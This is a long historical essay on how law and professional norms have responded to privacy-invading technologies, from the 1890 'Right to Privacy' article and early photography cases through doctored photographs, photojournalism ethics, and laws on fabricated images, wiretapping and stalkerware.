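In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis argued that judges could protect privacy without waiting for a legislature. They complained at least as much about newspaper gossip as about cameras.

Warren and Brandeis thought libel law was the wrong tool because it compensates people only for damage to their standing with others. A person who is merely distressed by a true or flattering publication gets nothing. They pointed out that courts already let people stop the publication of private letters, diaries and drawings, however worthless. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), a court stopped a man from publishing a catalogue that described etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert. Copyright would not have prevented a mere description, so Warren and Brandeis concluded that the judges were protecting something other than property, which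 the two men called "inviolate personality".

The last step in Warren and Brandeis's argument depended on the camera. When a photographer could seldom take a picture unless the subject was consciously "sitting" for it, they wrote, contract law might have protected people well enough. Now that photographers could take pictures secretly, the victim needed a right that held against everyone, including people with whom the victim had no contract.

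The right that Warren and Brandeis proposed would not cover matters of public interest, facts that people had published themselves or, in most cases, spoken gossip. Truth would be no defence, nor would a lack of malice. Victims could sue for damages and occasionally get an injunction. Warren and Brandeis would also have welcomed criminal penalties, but those required legislation. Their proposal concerned publication, and they did not suggest restricting cameras. They thought that the law could reach only the more flagrant breaches of decency and perhaps should not try to suppress everything that offended good taste, which left ordinary snapshots to be governed by manners.

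### Abigail Roberson and the flour advertisement

New York's highest court considered their argument twelve years later. Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, had a portrait taken at a local studio for her own use. According to Gandhi (2026), *A Teen Girl’s Stolen Photo Sparked America’s First Battle Over Image Rights*, she saw her face on a neighbour's bag of flour some months later. The Franklin Mills Company had obtained the picture, and its printer had produced about 25,000 copies with the slogan "Flour of the Family". Later accounts disagree about whether the company posted the copies throughout her home town or around the world. Her complaint said they were displayed in stores, warehouses, saloons and other public places. People who recognised her jeered at her, and she took to her bed and needed a doctor. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the advertisements.

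Roberson won in the lower courts but lost in the New York Court of Appeals on 27 June 1902, by four votes to three (*Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*). Chief Judge Alton B. Parker wrote that the portrait was a good one and that other women would have taken its use as a compliment. He left open a claim for libel and gave her 20 days to amend her complaint. Such a claim might have succeeded if the company had posed her in a ridiculous way or used her face to sell medicine.

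His main objection was that such a right would have no clear limit. No court had recognised it before 1890, he said, and a judge who accepted it for pictures would have to accept it for written descriptions, comments on a person's looks and even spoken insults. It would also cover a portrait taken on the street by "an impertinent individual with a camera". He expected a flood of lawsuits, some of them close to absurd. A legislature could avoid this, he said, by forbidding the use of someone's picture in advertising without consent, because such a rule would apply only to the cases it named.

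In a dissent quoted in Eddy's *John Clinton Gray*, Judge John Clinton Gray argued that it would be a reproach to the courts if they could not extend old principles to a wrong that new social or commercial conditions had made possible. The newspapers mostly agreed with him. The *New York Times* called the use of Roberson's face a "savage and horrible practice", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law*.

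In 1903 the New York legislature did what Parker had suggested and made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The person could also sue for damages and an order to stop. This use rule did not affect the sale of cameras, the taking of snapshots or the showing of them to friends. Its scope was less clear for newspapers, and in *Moser v. Press Publishing Co* (1908) the New York Supreme Court had to consider whether the statute covered a newspaper publication. The main rule remains in force as sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, and New York's courts still recognise no broader right of privacy, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

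Roberson herself never received compensation. In 1904 Parker ran for president and complained about photographers, telling the Associated Press that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fearing "some fellow with a camera". Roberson replied in an open letter, which the *New York Times* printed: "I take this opportunity to remind you that you have no such right."

### Georgia and Germany choose broader rights

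The New York statute did not protect people elsewhere. In 1904 an Iowa photographer sold the negatives of Elizabeth Peck, a widow, to Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. The company published her portrait in newspapers across the country under another name. Peck was not a nurse and did not drink, but the accompanying testimonial presented her as a nurse who had long used the whiskey herself and given it to her patients.

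In 1905, the Supreme Court of Georgia became the first state high court to side with someone in this position. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co*, an Atlanta insurance agent had obtained a negative of the artist Paolo Pavesich from a photographer and used the portrait in a newspaper advertisement. The advertisement showed Pavesich as "the man who did" buy life insurance, beside a sickly man who had not, and included a statement of satisfaction from him. Pavesich had never made the statement and had no policy with the company. The judges unanimously held that he could sue for invasion of privacy as well as for libel.

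Justice Cobb, who wrote the opinion, rejected Parker's reasoning and adopted Gray's. He derived a right to privacy from natural law and personal liberty, arguing that a person who may appear in public may also withdraw from it. To address Parker's fear of endless lawsuits, he limited the right. Freedom of the press would restrict it, and people who sought public office would give up part of it, but an advertisement did not count as an exercise of press freedom. The court also held that consent given for one purpose does not extend to every other purpose, which is close to the idea that Nissenbaum later developed into contextual integrity. According to Smithsonian magazine, nearly every other state court eventually followed Georgia, despite the fear of many absurd lawsuits.

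Germany's law followed a scandal over Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor. After he died in 1898, two photographers got into his house at night and photographed his corpse. McClean's *The Dead Bismarck* describes how the newspapers refused to publish the picture, so the men advertised for a buyer in the *Tägliche Rundschau* on 2 August. The police confiscated the plates, and civil and criminal proceedings began in 1899. German law did not yet recognise a right to one's own image, and the case strengthened the campaign for one.

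The result was a 1907 German statute, the *Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie*. Section 22 requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays their likeness, and their relatives' consent for ten years after their death. In cases of doubt, payment for posing counts as consent. The statute goes much further than New York's rule because it also covers noncommercial uses. Like the American rules, it restricts what people do with a picture but not the taking of it.

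### What people got used to

People got used to cameras, probably in part because they shared in the benefits. They took pictures of their children and pets, posed with their heads through holes in newspapers, and played "snapshooting", a kind of tag in which one player tried to photograph another who was running away. Brides began to plan their weddings around the photographs.

Norms for hand-held cameras took a long time to develop. In 1900, twelve years after the Kodak appeared, the *Ladies' Home Journal* was still complaining that the etiquette of "the kodaker" had not kept pace with the camera (quoted at the start of Lake 2019, in *Kodak Camera*). The *Rethinking Propriety* bibliography lists British press items about the camera fiend from 1889 to 1911. Because it was compiled for a study of a novel about a camera fiend, it can show that complaints continued but not whether they were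 rising or falling. It also includes Robert Mensel's 1991 article on amateur photography and the right of privacy in New York, which covers 1885 to 1915. The number of photographers kept growing, and by 1911 a newspaper trade journal called the news photographer "almost omnipresent" (*American Heritage*).

Etiquette eventually settled most disputes about snapshots, in the sense that people took billions of them without a general law against photographing strangers. But most Americans in Pew's 2024 survey still held roughly the view of the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900, that a considerate person asks first. Nobody surveyed opinion in the 1890s, so we cannot tell whether this norm grew stronger or just persisted.

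A ban on the Kodak might have been enforceable at first. Eastman's firm claimed in 1889 to be the only maker of film, and most early owners depended on its factory to develop their pictures, so the firm was the kind of chokepoint that makes bans enforceable. I doubt that a ban would have been worth it, since millions of people would have lost a harmless pleasure. It also would not have helped Roberson, Peck or Pavesich, because professional photographers took the pictures in all three cases. Their problem was that photographers sold or gave negatives to advertisers, who needed attractive and respectable faces at a time when there were no professional models or stock photographs. Decency did not restrain the people who profited from this trade, because they never had to face the people in the portraits.

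This slow adjustment mostly harmed women. Before Bradley's order, women at Asbury Park had protected themselves by staying out of the water. In 1892 the El Paso Times' *Photographers in England* reprinted a letter from a young woman who complained that men with hand cameras thought it "the greatest fun" to catch girls in undignified positions. She had heard of an amateur who photographed a woman sitting with a male friend, then passed the picture round a hotel smoking room, where her husband saw it. The story is second-hand. Neither New York's statute nor Georgia's ruling on advertising would clearly have helped the photographed woman, since the photographer was not selling anything.

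Advertisers also preferred women's faces, and the legal historian Jessica Lake argues in *The Face that Launched a Thousand Lawsuits* that women established the American right to privacy by suing over the misuse of their images. Roberson, who had no wealth or connections, did not try to profit from her fame and became a music teacher.

Nobody counted the women who put up with such pictures. Some altered pictures were worse than anything a Kodak could produce by itself. In 1888 the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had an amateur photographer arrested for selling pictures that joined the heads of "innocent women" to other women's naked bodies.

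## Doctored photographs, from the darkroom to Photoshop

The composite nudes that led to an arrest in 1888 required no new invention, because photographers had been altering pictures since the 1840s. Early plates could not record both a landscape and the sky above it, so photographers printed the two from separate negatives. Portrait studios employed artists to smooth away their customers' wrinkles. A photographer could also expose one negative twice, or cut up several and join the pieces. *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (Djangi, 2024) describes a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback at a Civil War camp, assembled in about 1902 from three photographs. Grant's head came from an 1864 portrait, and the horse and body belonged to another general. Doubts about it arose only in 2007, when a Library of Congress assistant refiling the print thought it looked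 wrong.

The public knew that photographs were being doctored. In 1869 a New York court heard fraud charges against William Mumler, who sold portraits in which dead relatives appeared behind the sitter. The *New York World* warned afterwards that photographs "may be made to lie with a most deceiving exactness". In 1897 the *New-York Tribune* called the belief that photographs do not lie an "exploded notion", according to Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*. Yet people who were sceptical of photographs in general could still believe particular ones. Expert witnesses testified that Mumler's ghosts were a trick, but many of his customers still thought they recognised their relatives.

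### The Senate bill of 1912

In 1911 tourists in Washington could buy a picture of themselves shaking hands with President William Howard Taft, whom they had never met. The pictures were especially popular with newly married couples, according to *Faked Photographs* (1912), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion. A federal prosecutor told the photographer to leave Taft out. No law forbade the pictures, so the photographer appealed to the White House, but it sided with the prosecutor and the trade stopped for a while. The Dominion's correspondent recalled an earlier fake that showed Theodore Roosevelt chatting to the black driver of a coal wagon. Roosevelt did not mind being shown with the driver but insisted that the meeting had never happened, and that ended the sales. A president could evidently stop the sale of a picture by objecting to it, at least while the sellers were a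 few known shops.

The matter became more serious in 1912, when the authorities caught a fugitive wanted for trafficking people and found he had a fake portrait of himself with Taft. He had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. According to PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025), the Justice Department then drafted a bill, which Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced on 29 July. Lodge was said to have come across a picture of himself with a stranger. The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of someone without that person's permission, and it also covered other pictures passed off as photographs. The penalty was up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $31,800 in today's money.

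The *Intelligencer Journal* of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, welcomed the bill. It called photography a "wonderful art" that was "manifestly in need of control against abuse", and wanted the states to pass similar laws. The magazine *American Photography* called the bill "indefensible" and predicted that photographers and publishers would be "continually liable to blackmailing suits", presumably from people who had agreed to a picture and later denied it.

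The bill died in the Senate, apparently without a vote. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912*, a version of the Pessimists Archive article with dated newspaper cuttings, includes the Pennsylvania headline "Wilson in 'Fake Photos'" from 7 March 1913, three days after Woodrow Wilson became president.

### What the bill would have outlawed

Lodge's bill would have covered the trafficker's portrait, but also the honeymooners' souvenirs and much else. On 8 September 1912, six weeks after he introduced it, the *New-York Tribune* printed photographs of the three main presidential candidates riding their parties' animals, with Taft on an elephant, Wilson on a donkey and Roosevelt on a moose. The firm Underwood and Underwood had fabricated all three. Readers could hardly have taken them for news, but the wording that survives in these accounts contains no exception for jokes. It also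 doesn't mention the dead, so read literally it would have banned the sale of the Grant composite, because Grant had died in 1885 and could not consent.

Pessimists Archive suggests that the law would today make it a federal crime to remove an object from an Instagram photograph without the permission of everyone in it. That depends on a court finding that a missing lamp post made the picture "untrue", which is doubtful, but photographers in 1912 could not have known where a court would draw the line.

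The bill would also have permitted some serious deceptions, because it depended on the consent of the person pictured, not on whether anyone was fooled. In 1913 a photograph appeared of Taft sitting on a carabao, the water buffalo that is the national animal of the Philippines. It was supposedly meant to win goodwill in a country that wanted independence from the United States. In 2018 the researcher Bob Couttie found a 1908 photograph of Taft on a horse in exactly the same pose. If Taft had approved the carabao picture, Lodge's bill would have allowed it.

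### The fakes nobody mentioned

Supporters of the bill talked about presidents and senators but apparently not about fake nudes, although newspapers had been reporting on them for more than twenty years. Jessica Lake's article in The Conversation, *In the 19th century a man was busted for pasting photos*, describes Le Grange Brown, a 30-year-old New York photographer accused in 1888 of showing and selling such pictures in saloons. Brown had photographed hundreds of young society women at social events, then pasted their heads onto pictures of naked women. He was probably the man Anthony Comstock had arrested, although the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* called Comstock's man an amateur and Lake calls Brown a professional.

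In 1891 Chicago police arrested a "gang of scamps" for selling fake nudes of society women. In 1905 another gang threatened to circulate "indecent trick photographs" unless its victims paid. Lodge's bill would have covered all of these photographs, since they were untrue and the women in them had not consented.

The law at the time was poorly suited to these cases. Comstock's campaign was against obscenity, which depends on how indecent a picture is, regardless of whose face is in it. A man who had humiliated hundreds of acquaintances had therefore committed much the same offence as a seller of ordinary nudes. Women were left to protect themselves, and in 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* advised them to find out about a photographer's character before letting him keep their negatives, which he might use "for base purposes".

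Pessimists Archive concludes that Congress could have banned fake nudes more than a century ago if Lodge's bill had focused on proven harms. The project collects examples of past panics about technology, so one would expect it to draw this lesson, which is partly right. A rule against composite nudes would not have affected the *Tribune* or the souvenir shops. But there is no record of why the Senate let the bill drop, and narrower proposals failed as well. In 1888 the House considered a bill to "protect ladies" by forbidding the use of women's portraits in advertising without their written consent. It was no broader than the rule New York adopted in 1903, but it failed after professional photographers vehemently opposed it. New York's legislature acted only after the Roberson case caused a public outcry, and the women in the composites understandably did not want that kind of publicity.

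We do not know how common fake nudes were before AI tools. Even Photoshop, which let users join faces to bodies on a computer, required considerable time and experience, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). If fake nudes were rare, the reason may have been this difficulty rather than decency.

### How newspapers gave up faking

Newspapers developed a norm against altered pictures only after a period of openly defending them. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) traces the change. In the mid-1880s American reporters borrowed the word "fake" from the theatre and the underworld and used it cheerfully for small embellishments, such as inventing the details of a wedding due to take place less than an hour before deadline. An 1894 handbook for young journalists recommended "truth in essentials, imagination in non-essentials".

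By the late 1890s the more serious papers promoted themselves as factual, and reporters who now thought of themselves as professionals were embarrassed by fakes. Even the sensational papers denounced fakes, whether or not they had stopped printing them. Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* posted signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

Photographers had the same argument a few years later. In 1902 one of them told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking, I admire legitimate faking", and the audience reportedly loved it. Tucher argues that this debate helped establish photojournalism as a separate profession with its own standards. Portrait photographers could keep removing wrinkles because their sitters paid them to, while newspaper readers were paying for a record of what had happened. The new standard spread slowly, and in the 1920s the *New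 York Evening Graphic* was still illustrating scandals with staged composites.

### The moving pyramids

Computers reopened the question in the early 1980s, when magazines and newspapers began to buy digital imaging machines, most often from a company called Scitex. The machines were very expensive but made altering a picture far easier than it had been in the darkroom, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*. *National Geographic* used the technology on its February 1982 cover. Gordon Gahan had taken a horizontal photograph of a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza, and the magazine's staff moved two of the pyramids closer together to fit it on the vertical cover.

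Readers might never have noticed, but Gahan saw the cover and complained. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, still defended the change two years later. Bronx Documentary Center's *Gordon Gahan* quotes a 1984 *New York Times* article in which Fred Ritchin reported Garrett's argument that the effect was the same as if the photographer had been standing a few feet to one side. Tom Kennedy, who later became the magazine's director of photography, called the alteration a mistake that the magazine would not repeat. Goldberg (2016), writing as the magazine's editor in *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, said that the outcry had been deserved and that "it's never OK to alter a photo".

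Garrett's argument is better than it sounds, since a photographer can change the apparent distance between two pyramids by walking a few steps, and no one calls the result a fake. Gahan also reportedly paid the camel riders to cross the frame repeatedly until he got the picture he wanted, which misrepresents the scene at least as much as the edit did. But an editor who accepts one harmless alteration has to judge every later one separately, and readers can't tell which ones he allowed. A complete ban is easier to explain and to check.

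The American National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) adopted a statement on digital manipulation in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995. In the statement, quoted in iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, the NPPA condemns changing what a photograph shows "in any way that deceives the public". It acknowledges that new tools can make changes almost undetectable but does not tell members to avoid the tools, so the statement resembles a rule on how to use them.

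### Why photojournalists could police themselves

The best-documented offender under this code is Allan Detrich, a photographer at the *Toledo Blade* in Ohio. He had been a Pulitzer Prize finalist and four times Ohio's news photographer of the year. In 2007 he was found to have submitted nearly 80 doctored pictures in 14 weeks. In one he removed a bystander's legs from the background, and in another he added a basketball. Donald Winslow of the NPPA was the first to alert the newspaper. Detrich left the newspaper within weeks. iMediaEthics says in one place that he was fired and in another that he resigned.

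This was possible partly because Detrich worked for an employer that could stop publishing him, and among colleagues who knew what an honest sports photograph looks like. Other news photographers also had an interest in exposing him, because one faker makes every news photograph less believable. Digital cameras usually leave evidence too. *National Geographic* requires photographers on assignment to hand in their "raw" files, which hold the data straight from the camera's sensor, much as it asks writers for their notes. Editors can then compare the published picture with the original. None of this applied to Le Grange Brown, whose saloon customers wanted fakes.

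An independent press matters as well. After Stalin's government executed Nikolai Yezhov, the former head of the secret police, official publications reprinted a 1937 photograph of him beside Stalin with Yezhov painted out. Soviet retouchers were professionals too, but the state employed all of them, and no rival newspaper could expose the change.

It is harder to say how well the norm works. The best figures come from World Press Photo, the largest photojournalism contest, which examines the original files of entries that reach its late rounds. In 2015 it asked for the files behind 92 entries, and the jury rejected 20 of them, or 22%, up from 8% the year before, according to iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries*. The sports category lost so many entries that the jury could give only two awards. Juror Patrick Baz of Agence France-Presse said the culprits included some of the biggest names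 in photography.

World Press Photo's organisers responded by writing a new code of ethics after 17 consultations with photographers, editors and publishers in 15 cities, according to 1854 Photography's *World Press Photo head Lars Boering on introducing stringent new Ethics Code* (2016). They also spelled out limits on changes to colour and contrast. In 2016 they disqualified 16% of 174 finalists, which TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* presented as an improvement.

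The improvement is small, and the number of disqualified entries rose from 20 to 29 because the contest checked nearly twice as many. But only seven of the 29 involved cloning, which means copying part of a picture over another part to hide or add something. The other 22 had extreme changes of tone or colour. Some photographers apologised, and several said they had mistakenly sent versions made for galleries. Photographers chose these pictures for a contest with prizes, and some knew that experts would check the files, so the rate among pictures in ordinary newspapers could be higher or lower. Nobody appears to have measured it.

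The contest has since become stricter. World Press Photo's *Verification process* requires two independent analysts to compare each original file with the entry, and the contest eliminates entrants who do not supply their files. Researchers then check captions and circumstances, which might catch some staging that comparing files would miss. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* also prohibits AI tools that enlarge and sharpen pictures, because they add information the camera never recorded. A contest can enforce a small ban on a capability like this because it controls who wins.

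Viewers also help enforce the rules. In May 2026 the camera maker Hasselblad announced 70 finalists for its competition, and people online almost immediately picked out a street photograph that looked AI-generated. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026) reported that the company investigated and disqualified the image.

A professional code does not bind anyone outside the profession. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, whom officers had arrested after protesters disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. It showed her in tears, although her expression in the original was neutral. PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026) reported that the NPPA condemned the post as misleading, and that a White House official called it a "meme". The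 homeland security secretary had published the original half an hour earlier, so anyone could compare the two. But the NPPA could not discipline the White House, which had no professional standing as a photographer.

### Labels on retouched advertisements

Advertisers have little reason to leave pictures unedited, since their customers are not paying for an accurate record, and critics have long blamed slimmed-down models for making girls and women unhappy with their bodies. Israel, France and Norway responded by requiring disclosure. Israel's law, passed in 2012, requires advertisers to state on the picture that a model was edited to look thinner. It also bars the use of underweight models, those with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) below 18.5. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial pictures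 edited to make a model's figure thinner or fuller. Norway's rule, in force since July 2022, covers changes to the shape, size or skin of a body, and applies to paid influencers as well as companies.

These labels are built-in signals, and the idea is that a woman who knows a picture is unreal will stop comparing herself with it. To test this, psychologists typically show one group of women fashion pictures with a disclaimer and another group the same pictures without it, then ask both how they feel about their bodies. In most of these studies the labels made no difference, and in a few they made women who were already prone to comparing themselves with others feel worse. Perhaps a label draws attention to the body in the picture, or perhaps most women already assume that advertisers retouch their pictures and so learn nothing new from the label.

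This is good evidence against the simplest argument for the labels, but it is not a full test of the laws. The experiments measure how people react to a handful of pictures in a single sitting. They do not show whether advertisers retouch less to avoid an unflattering label, which might matter more than the label's effect on viewers. Testing that would require comparing advertisements before and after each law, ideally with those in a neighbouring country without such a law.

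### Fabricated images of children

The United States tried one outright ban on a class of fabricated pictures. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court had allowed governments to ban the distribution of child sexual abuse images even when they were not legally obscene, because making them involved abusing a child. By the mid-1990s, people could use computers to generate such images without abusing a child, or to make them by altering innocent photographs of real children. Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 to cover both.

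One of its provisions prohibited any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, including pictures made entirely by computer and films in which adults played teenagers. Another covered material advertised in a way that gave the impression it showed minors. A third covered "morphed" images, which are pictures altered so that an identifiable child seems to be taking part in a sexual act.

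The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the first two, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, reasoned that *Ferber* depended on how the pictures were made, and that a computer-generated image records no crime and its production has no victim. The Act also covered serious films, regardless of their artistic value.

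The government argued that offenders might use such images to lure children or to encourage themselves, and that prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a given picture was real if convincing fakes were legal. Kennedy replied that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought a ban might be justified if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images. AI image generators have made that possibility much less hypothetical than it was in 2002.

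The Court left the provision on morphed images in place without ruling on it, mainly because the challengers had not contested it. Kennedy remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children and are in that respect closer to those in *Ferber*. Lower courts have since had to decide whether that is enough to justify a conviction. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on pornographic pictures of adults. Nobody had abused the children to make the pictures, but the children were recognisable, and the court held that the harm to them was sufficient. Pascale (2023) reviews the appeals courts' decisions on morphed images and applies them to deepfake pornography, in which AI has inserted a real person.

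Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which made it a crime to offer or request child sexual abuse images. The Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008), because the First Amendment does not protect offers to take part in illegal transactions.

The morphed-image provision offers roughly the protection that Lodge's bill could have given the women in the composites. It covers only sexual, altered pictures of identifiable people, so it does not threaten newspaper cartoonists or souvenir shops. But it protects only minors. Congress first made it a federal crime to publish a fabricated nude of an adult without consent in the Take It Down Act of 2025, 137 years after Comstock arrested the photographer.

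## Hidden listening devices and lie detectors, where prohibition partly held

American legislators have been more willing to ban tools for secret listening than tools for altering pictures. A 1968 law made it a crime to make, sell or own equipment designed mainly for eavesdropping. A 1988 law stopped most private employers from giving lie-detector tests, which record a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweat to try to detect lies. Both laws are still in force and have lasted decades longer than Saudi Arabia's ban on camera phones. But the 1968 law exempted the police and did little against spyware, and after the 1988 law many employers switched to written honesty tests.

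### Forty years of unclear law

In 1911 the private detective William Burns made national headlines with a hidden microphone. History News Network's *How the Public Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Wiretapping* recounts how a business group hired him to investigate the Ohio legislature. His agents put a dictograph, a device sold as an office intercom, under a couch in a Cincinnati hotel. Another agent offered bribes to legislators there while a stenographer in the next room wrote down their replies.

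Wiretapping, or connecting to a telephone line to overhear calls, reached the Supreme Court in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Federal agents had tapped the phones of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without trespassing on his property. The justices held, five to four, that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote the opinion. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, echoing his 1890 article on privacy.

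Congress addressed wiretapping in the Communications Act of 1934, but the wording was ambiguous. Section 605 provided that nobody without the sender's authority could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" it. *What Was the Wiretap?*, The Nation's review of the historian Brian Hochman's book *The Listeners*, explains that the word "and" caused trouble for decades. The section could be read as banning all wiretapping, or as banning it only if the eavesdropper also shared what he had heard. Federal officials preferred the second reading, which let them listen as long as they kept the results within the government. The New Republic's review of the book points out that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, had called wiretapping "unethical" and threatened to dismiss any employee who did it, yet his agents tapped Martin Luther King's phones in 1963.

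Hochman found strong public resistance to every form of electronic surveillance until the 1960s. Americans had known about telephone taps for decades by then, so this fits poorly with Castro and McQuinn's privacy panic cycle, in which fear subsides as people get to know a technology. Their unease grew when the transistor made very small microphones practical. In 1959 a team led by the former prosecutor Samuel Dash published *The Eavesdroppers*, a study of wiretapping by police and private detectives. Some readers took it as an attack on the police. According to The Nation, a Brooklyn district attorney warned that a ban would give criminals "carte blanche" and proposed replacing the word "eavesdropping" with a phrase about scientific devices for fighting crime.

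Senator Edward Long wanted to ban wiretapping by both police and private citizens. At his invitation, the private detective Hal Lipset showed a Senate subcommittee a bug hidden in the olive of a martini. The ABA Journal's *The Modern Law Library* says the stunt alarmed legislators so much that they banned the "martini olive transmitter" in 1968. Long's own bill, the Right to Privacy Act of 1967, did not become law.

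Also in 1967, the Supreme Court abandoned the reasoning of *Olmstead*. In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth to hear a gambler's calls. The justices held that this was a search, even though the agents never entered the booth, because the caller was entitled to assume that nobody else was listening. Police therefore needed a judge's approval to use such devices, and legislators had to decide how officers would obtain it.

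In Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, Congress let police tap phones and plant bugs with a court order when investigating certain crimes. The Act forbade everyone else to intercept a conversation without the consent of at least one participant, and it banned equipment made for intercepting conversations. Long had wanted to end police wiretapping, but the Act made it routine. Hochman, whom Reason quotes, thinks the privacy laws of the period "had the ironic effect of normalizing taps and bugs".

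### What the equipment ban achieved

The ban on equipment is now section 2512 of title 18 of the United States Code, which TRAC, a data-gathering project at Syracuse University, reproduces on its page *18 USC Sec. 2512*. The section covers any device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. A person who makes, possesses, sells or ships one across state lines, knowing or having reason to know what it is for, can go to prison for up to five years. This is a full capability ban, and unlike Britain's new ban on nudification tools, it covers possession.

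According to the Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, the section also forbids advertising any device, even an ordinary one, for use in secret interception. A shop may therefore sell a voice recorder, but may not advertise it as a way to bug a husband's car. Congress updated the section to cover electronic communications in 1986 and online advertising in 2002. Phone companies, government agencies and their contractors are exempt.

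Nobody counted private bugs before or after 1968, so the ban's effect on their number is unknown. It did give sellers a reason to disguise their products. Reason's review describes wiretapping equipment sold as "answering machines", a remote listening device that returned as a "baby monitor", and lax enforcement against private wiretappers. Bugs are hard to separate from legitimate devices because a real baby monitor also sends the sound of one room to another, though the parents know it is there. A test based on a device's main purpose protects those parents, but a dishonest seller can find an innocent purpose for almost anything. Shops that specialised in spying equipment could also sell hidden cameras that recorded no sound, which section 2512 does not cover because it protects communications.

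The exemption for government was far larger, but its use was documented because judges and prosecutors must report each wiretap under the 1968 Act and similar state laws. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005* lists 1,773 completed wiretaps. By 2015 authorisations had reached 4,148, and judges had rejected no requests, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025* gives a lower figure of 1,735 for 2025. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases the year before, so part of the latest fall reflects its workload.

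The lack of refusals does not prove that the requirement of a court order means little, because prosecutors may decline to submit weak requests, and the reports do not cover requests they never made. Cost and encryption also restrain wiretapping. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963. Officers met encryption in 525 of the wiretaps reported for that year and could not read the messages in 486 of them. The totals leave out intelligence surveillance, which has its own court, and illegal taps by officers or anyone else. They are good evidence that the Act brought police wiretapping under a procedure, but they do not show that the Act reduced it.

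### Spyware on a partner's phone

Someone skilled had to build a bug into a martini olive, and someone had to place it near the victim. Today a suspicious spouse can install an app on a partner's phone in a few minutes and read the partner's messages from then on. Critics call such software stalkerware.

The best-documented American seller is Bryan Fleming of Michigan, who ran the company pcTattletale. In a YouTube video, he recommended its app to people who doubted a spouse's honesty and promised that the spouse would not be able to see it. The app recorded video of everything the victim did on the phone. The company's website promoted illegal uses of the app while warning customers against them. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports that an undercover agent approached Fleming as a customer and marketing partner. He pleaded guilty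 in January 2026 to one count under the equipment ban. In April a judge fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served.

He was the first stalkerware maker convicted since 2014, when the maker of an app called StealthGenie paid a $500,000 fine and also avoided prison. Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that federal investigators had been looking into more than 100 such companies since June 2021. TRAC's page listed only two prosecutions under section 2512 for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but that year had not yet ended when the page was published.

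Fleming was an unusually easy target. SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case* explains that investigators chose him because he worked inside the United States. He also advertised under his own name, and heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* found archived pages offering his software as early as 2008. Even so, he stayed in business for about a year and a half after his arrest in December 2022, closing only when an intruder exposed the company's data. The intruder counted 138,000 customers, whereas Fleming told the court he had gained about 1,200 a year. No victim sent the judge a statement, and many may never have learned that they had been spied on.

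The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has taken a different approach by keeping particular companies out of the business. In 2019 it barred Retina-X from selling monitoring apps unless the company took significant steps to ensure customers used them for legitimate purposes, according to Security Today's *FTC Bans Company From Selling ‘Stalkerware’ Monitoring Apps* (2019). Two years later the FTC (2021) banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business altogether and ordered the company to notify people whose phones carried the app. Hunton's *FTC Bans Stalkerware App Company from the Surveillance Business* describes this as the agency's first such market ban and notes that a hacker had taken about 2,200 people's personal information from SpyFone's server. The FTC later refused Zuckerman's request to lift the order.

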